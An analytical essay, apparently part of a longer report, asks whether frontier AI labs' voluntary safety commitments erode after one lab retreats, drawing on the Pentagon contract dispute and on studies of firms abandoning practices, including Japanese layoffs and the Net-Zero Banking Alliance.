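| Google | February 4, 2025 | Dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance | Democracies should lead in a global competition over AI |

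On November 7, 2024, three days after Meta's announcement, Anthropic said it would partner with Palantir and Amazon to supply Claude to American intelligence and defense agencies. Three days is too little time to negotiate such a deal in response, so the two companies more likely acted for a common reason, such as growing demand from the US government.

OpenAI's example may have made the later changes easier, because each company that accepted military work made it look less unusual. But no company cited another lab's policy among its stated reasons. Concern about China and the prospect of government contracts could have produced the same sequence without copying.

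In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later asked the companies to allow all lawful uses of their models. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It held to both limits in the same week that it gave up its promise to pause. The government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

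Anthropic's rivals did not join its refusal. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work. On February 27, hours after the government acted against Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks. Altman said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. He asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab. But the contract allowed use for all lawful purposes, wording that Anthropic had resisted. A few days later, after heavy criticism, OpenAI added more explicit language against domestic surveillance.

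OpenAI therefore adopted Anthropic's limits in its public description of the deal but agreed to broader terms than Anthropic would accept. Anthropic's stand may have made it harder for OpenAI to sign without mentioning surveillance. The criticism better explains the later amendment.

An appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A California court had ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

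In this case, the pressure to relax the rules came mainly from the government, which was also a customer. A lab that refused the Pentagon's terms could lose the contract to a competitor and face a penalty. That gives other labs a reason to accept weaker limits even if they don't want to copy anyone.

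## What other industries did when a leading firm dropped a practice

Nine months is a short time to judge whether Anthropic's retreat will weaken the other labs' frameworks. Companies in other industries have dropped established practices one after another, sometimes over many years. There is much less research on why this happens than on adoption. Gaba and Dokko (2016), in *Learning to let go*, observe that the few studies of abandonment have mostly examined whether it spreads the same way adoption does. The three best-known studies don't isolate the effect of a single leader's exit, so they are only indirect evidence about Anthropic's case.

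### Radio stations and stock analysts

In *Jumping Ship*, Greve (1995) studied radio stations that gave up a music format. He argued that abandonment spreads because managers can't predict how their current strategy or the alternatives will perform, so they look to other companies for clues. His results supported the idea that stations were more influenced by departures their managers could easily observe. Corporate links between stations in different markets were an important route by which abandonment spread.

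The format was easy listening. Gaba and Dokko point out that "adult contemporary" was replacing it at the time, so it is unclear whether stations were copying each other in dropping easy listening or in adopting adult contemporary. The stations may also have had a common reason to drop it. Ross (2005), in *A Return To 25-54itis?*, recalls that easy listening collapsed within a year, at a time when owners had realized they had overpaid for their stations and many stopped trying to reach listeners outside the 25-to-54 age group.

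The same ambiguity could arise with AI labs. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with Risk Reports and a safety roadmap. If another lab later did the same, it might be because it liked the replacement, not because Anthropic's example reassured it that it could drop its own promise.

In a later study, published in 2001, Greve, Hayagreeva Rao and Gerald Davis tracked when stock analysts started and stopped covering companies listed on NASDAQ. Analysts were more likely to start covering a company if their peers had recently done so. Those who followed their peers tended to overestimate the company's future profits, and were then more likely to drop it. This suggests that practices adopted through imitation are more likely to be abandoned. If labs behave like these analysts, a lab that wrote a framework because its rivals had one would give it up sooner than a lab that wrote one to deal with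 a problem of its own.

Gaba and Dokko studied American information technology firms that had set up units to invest in start-ups. In 2000 more than 300 corporations invested nearly $16 billion in this way. The stock market then collapsed, such investment fell 81 percent in the first quarter of 2001, and many firms closed their units. Firms that had made more investments were less likely to quit and were less influenced by other firms' exits. Units run by former venture capitalists tended to follow the exits of venture capital firms, while units run by people from inside the company tended to follow those of its industry peers.

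By analogy, a lab should be more likely to keep its safety framework after a rival drops one if staff use the framework every week than if it exists mainly on paper. A safety team recruited from METR's professional circle might also pay more attention to METR's advice than to what other labs do. Nobody has tested either idea on AI labs.

### Safety in numbers in Japan

Large Japanese companies used to hire people straight from school or university and keep them until they retired, traditionally in their mid-fifties. This was an implicit contract, and a company that broke it risked its reputation with recruits, customers and the press. After Japan's economic bubble burst in 1991, many managers concluded they had too many employees.

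Ahmadjian and Robinson (2001), in *Safety in Numbers*, studied how these companies came to cut jobs anyway. A draft from February of that year, *Downsizing and the Deinstitutionalization of Permanent Employment in Japan*, gives the details. The researchers followed 1,638 listed companies in 18 industries from 1990 to 1997 and recorded a cut whenever a company's workforce shrank by at least 5 percent in a year. About 4 percent of the companies made such a cut in 1991, and 24 percent in 1996. By 1997 more than half had made at least one. Ahmadjian and Robinson then estimated how a company's chance of cutting jobs depended on its finances, its other traits, and how many other companies had made cuts in the previous three years.

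Low profits and weak sales growth made job cuts more likely. But companies that were large, old, prestigious, high-paying or wholly Japanese-owned held back at first. They had more to lose from bad publicity, or depended more on the loyalty of highly trained staff. Ahmadjian and Robinson measured prestige by how often a company appeared in a yearly ranking of the employers most attractive to graduates. Companies with more foreign shareholders, who cared less about permanent employment, were quicker to cut jobs.

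As job cuts became more common, the reluctant companies caught up. Ahmadjian and Robinson called this effect "safety in numbers". The press and public may single out one company that breaks a norm, but when hundreds do so, each is less likely to be noticed, and its managers can tell employees that everyone else is doing the same. In 1993, before such cuts were common, the electronics company Pioneer told 35 senior employees to choose between retirement and dismissal. The media treated this as a sign that permanent employment was ending, and Pioneer backed down within weeks. A few years later, similar announcements by other companies attracted little attention.

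The draft's estimates show roughly how much cover the older companies needed. If *s* is the share of companies making cuts in an average year over the previous three years, each extra year of a company's age changes its score for readiness to cut jobs by about:

*−0.011 + 0.058s*

When *s*, the share of companies cutting jobs each year, is 6 percent, close to its lowest value in the study, the result is clearly negative, which means older companies are more reluctant to cut jobs. The result reaches zero when *s* is about 19 percent, which was also about its highest value in the study, so by that point the reluctance that came with age had more or less disappeared.

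In this account, the most respected companies are the last to drop a practice, whereas in ordinary imitation prestigious companies lead. Ahmadjian and Robinson suggest that the difference depends on whether people regard the new behavior as legitimate. An earlier study by Art Budros found that larger companies were more likely to cut jobs in the United States, where shareholders welcomed the cuts.

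Ahmadjian and Robinson considered several other explanations. The safety-in-numbers effect remained after they allowed for the possibility that large companies waited only because they could afford to lose money for longer. Job cuts also remained closely tied to poor results, whereas healthy companies should have started making them too if cuts had become fashionable. Growing pessimism doesn't fit well either, because cuts kept increasing after business confidence began to recover from its low point in 1994.

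Their method still has an important weakness. The share of other companies making cuts is almost the same for every company in a given year, so eight years of data provide only about eight different values. Anything else that changed steadily during the 1990s and mattered most to large, old companies could have produced the same pattern. Ahmadjian and Robinson accepted that they couldn't completely rule this out.

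The effect was also mostly too weak to detect for cuts of 10 percent or more, although it was still clear for prestigious companies. Ahmadjian and Robinson's explanation is that cuts this large were rare enough to stand out even when many companies were making smaller ones. In Matthew Kraatz and Edward Zajac's 1996 study of American liberal arts colleges that introduced professional programs, the number of colleges that had already done so did not seem to matter. Ahmadjian and Robinson suggest that colleges may watch a few chosen peers rather than the whole population. Frontier labs probably do the same.

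### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks provide a closer parallel to the labs' safety frameworks, because they made voluntary public promises to limit a risk that competitors could choose to ignore. In 2021 a group of them formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance under the UN Environment Programme's Finance Initiative. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Members promised to align the greenhouse gas emissions linked to their lending with net zero by 2050 and to set targets for 2030.

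Several American banks threatened to quit the alliance in 2022, long before they left. The banks, which included JPMorgan and Bank of America, objected to stricter enforcement, according to GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*. The alliance then clarified that it would not impose additional requirements. But in March 2024 its members voted to extend their targets to the bonds and shares they help clients issue, UNEP FI (2024) announced.

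Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024. Goldman Sachs announced on December 6 that it was leaving the climate group, and Wells Fargo, Citi, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley soon followed, according to BusinessWorld's *Exodus by big Wall Street banks from top climate group worries advocates*. JPMorgan was the last of the six biggest American banks to leave, on January 7, 2025. Republican politicians had warned banks about their membership, and some lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust rules, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

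By April all the major Canadian banks had left too, according to ESG Today's *Net Zero Banking Alliance Drops Requirement to Align Financing with 1.5°C*. That month the remaining members voted to turn requirements into recommendations and to change the goal from limiting warming to 1.5 degrees to keeping it "well below 2 degrees, striving for 1.5", according to GTR's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*. *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target* (Furness, 2025) reports that their chair told Reuters the change reflected how slowly the wider economy was moving.

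The alliance closed despite the looser rules. On August 27 its steering group asked members to vote on replacing the alliance with guidance that any bank could use. On October 3, ten months after Goldman Sachs left, the alliance announced that members had agreed and that it would close immediately.

### Contagion or common pressure

The six banks that left the alliance in 32 days may have been copying each other, but they also faced the same political pressure. Argus Media's *US banks withdraw from global climate alliance* (2025) pointed out that all six were American and left after Trump's victory. In a letter to members dated December 31, the head of the alliance's secretariat acknowledged the difficult political environment and predicted more American departures, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Major US banks exit net-zero alliance*.

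Contagion may still have determined how quickly the banks left. Political pressure could have made all six want to leave, and Goldman Sachs could have made leaving easier for the others by going first. Each departure may also have left the remaining members more exposed. While all six were members, a hostile politician had six large American banks to criticize, but after five had left, JPMorgan would have faced that criticism alone. These are inferences, since GTR reports that the banks gave no official reasons for leaving.

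The Canadian departures fit contagion somewhat better, because American politicians have less power over Canadian banks. But some of those banks do a lot of business in the United States, so they faced some of that pressure too. A simple count of departures would also mislead, because it would include the Dutch bank Triodos as another bank following Goldman Sachs. Triodos left in April to protest the weaker rules, according to BusinessGreen's *Net Zero Banking Alliance votes 'overwhelmingly' to loosen requirements*.

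Asset managers had a similar group, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative. It suspended its activities shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left in January 2025, according to ESG Dive (2025). Of these cases, this is the closest to a shared practice collapsing because a leading firm left, but American asset managers were under much the same political pressure as the banks, which may also explain the suspension.

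### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

Five frontier labs can't give one another the cover that hundreds of Japanese companies could. Journalists, employees and watchdog groups read each new version of a framework, so a lab that openly dropped a well-known promise would stand out even if two others had already done so. The Japanese results for larger cuts suggest that cover works better for small changes, which for labs would include replacing "will" with "may", as xAI did in 2025. Still, a small group can break up quickly. Only six American banks left in the first wave, and each exit left the remaining members noticeably more isolated.

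In Japan, the companies with the best reputations waited for others to cut jobs first, whereas Anthropic, the lab best known for its safety promises, was the first to withdraw one openly. It may have had more to gain, since its promise to pause was unusually demanding. Ahmadjian and Robinson counted every company's job cuts equally, so their study doesn't show whether a respected company's exit protects later ones from criticism more than an obscure company's does. If it does, Anthropic's withdrawal in February 2026 gave rivals a good chance to weaken their own commitments, yet Google tightened its framework in April.

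The main difference between the banks and AI labs may be that outside pressure pushes them in opposite directions. American politicians threatened banks for belonging to the alliance, whereas California and the European Union require large AI developers to manage severe risks and document how they do it. If political pressure was the main reason banks left, we wouldn't expect Anthropic's retreat to set off a similar wave. That could change if a government began to punish labs for their safeguards, as the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on military use.

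A bank could also leave the alliance just by announcing it, but a lab covered by California's law can't drop its framework that way. Other industries' experience is therefore most relevant to what remains voluntary for labs, including promises to pause, the strictness of thresholds and access for embedded evaluators.

Antitrust law makes joint promises more fragile than individual ones. Each lab writes its own framework, so it is less exposed to an accusation of conspiracy than a bank that had joined an alliance with its competitors. A formal agreement among labs to slow down, like the one alleged in the chatbot subscribers' lawsuit, would be much more like the alliance.

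Labs also have less feedback than the companies in these studies. Radio stations have ratings, and analysts can compare their forecasts with reported profits, but labs have no such measure of whether a safeguard works. Greve's argument implies that this uncertainty should make labs more likely to follow one another. If a respected lab dropped a useful safeguard and nothing went wrong for a year, its rivals might conclude that they didn't need the safeguard either, even if the first lab had only been lucky.
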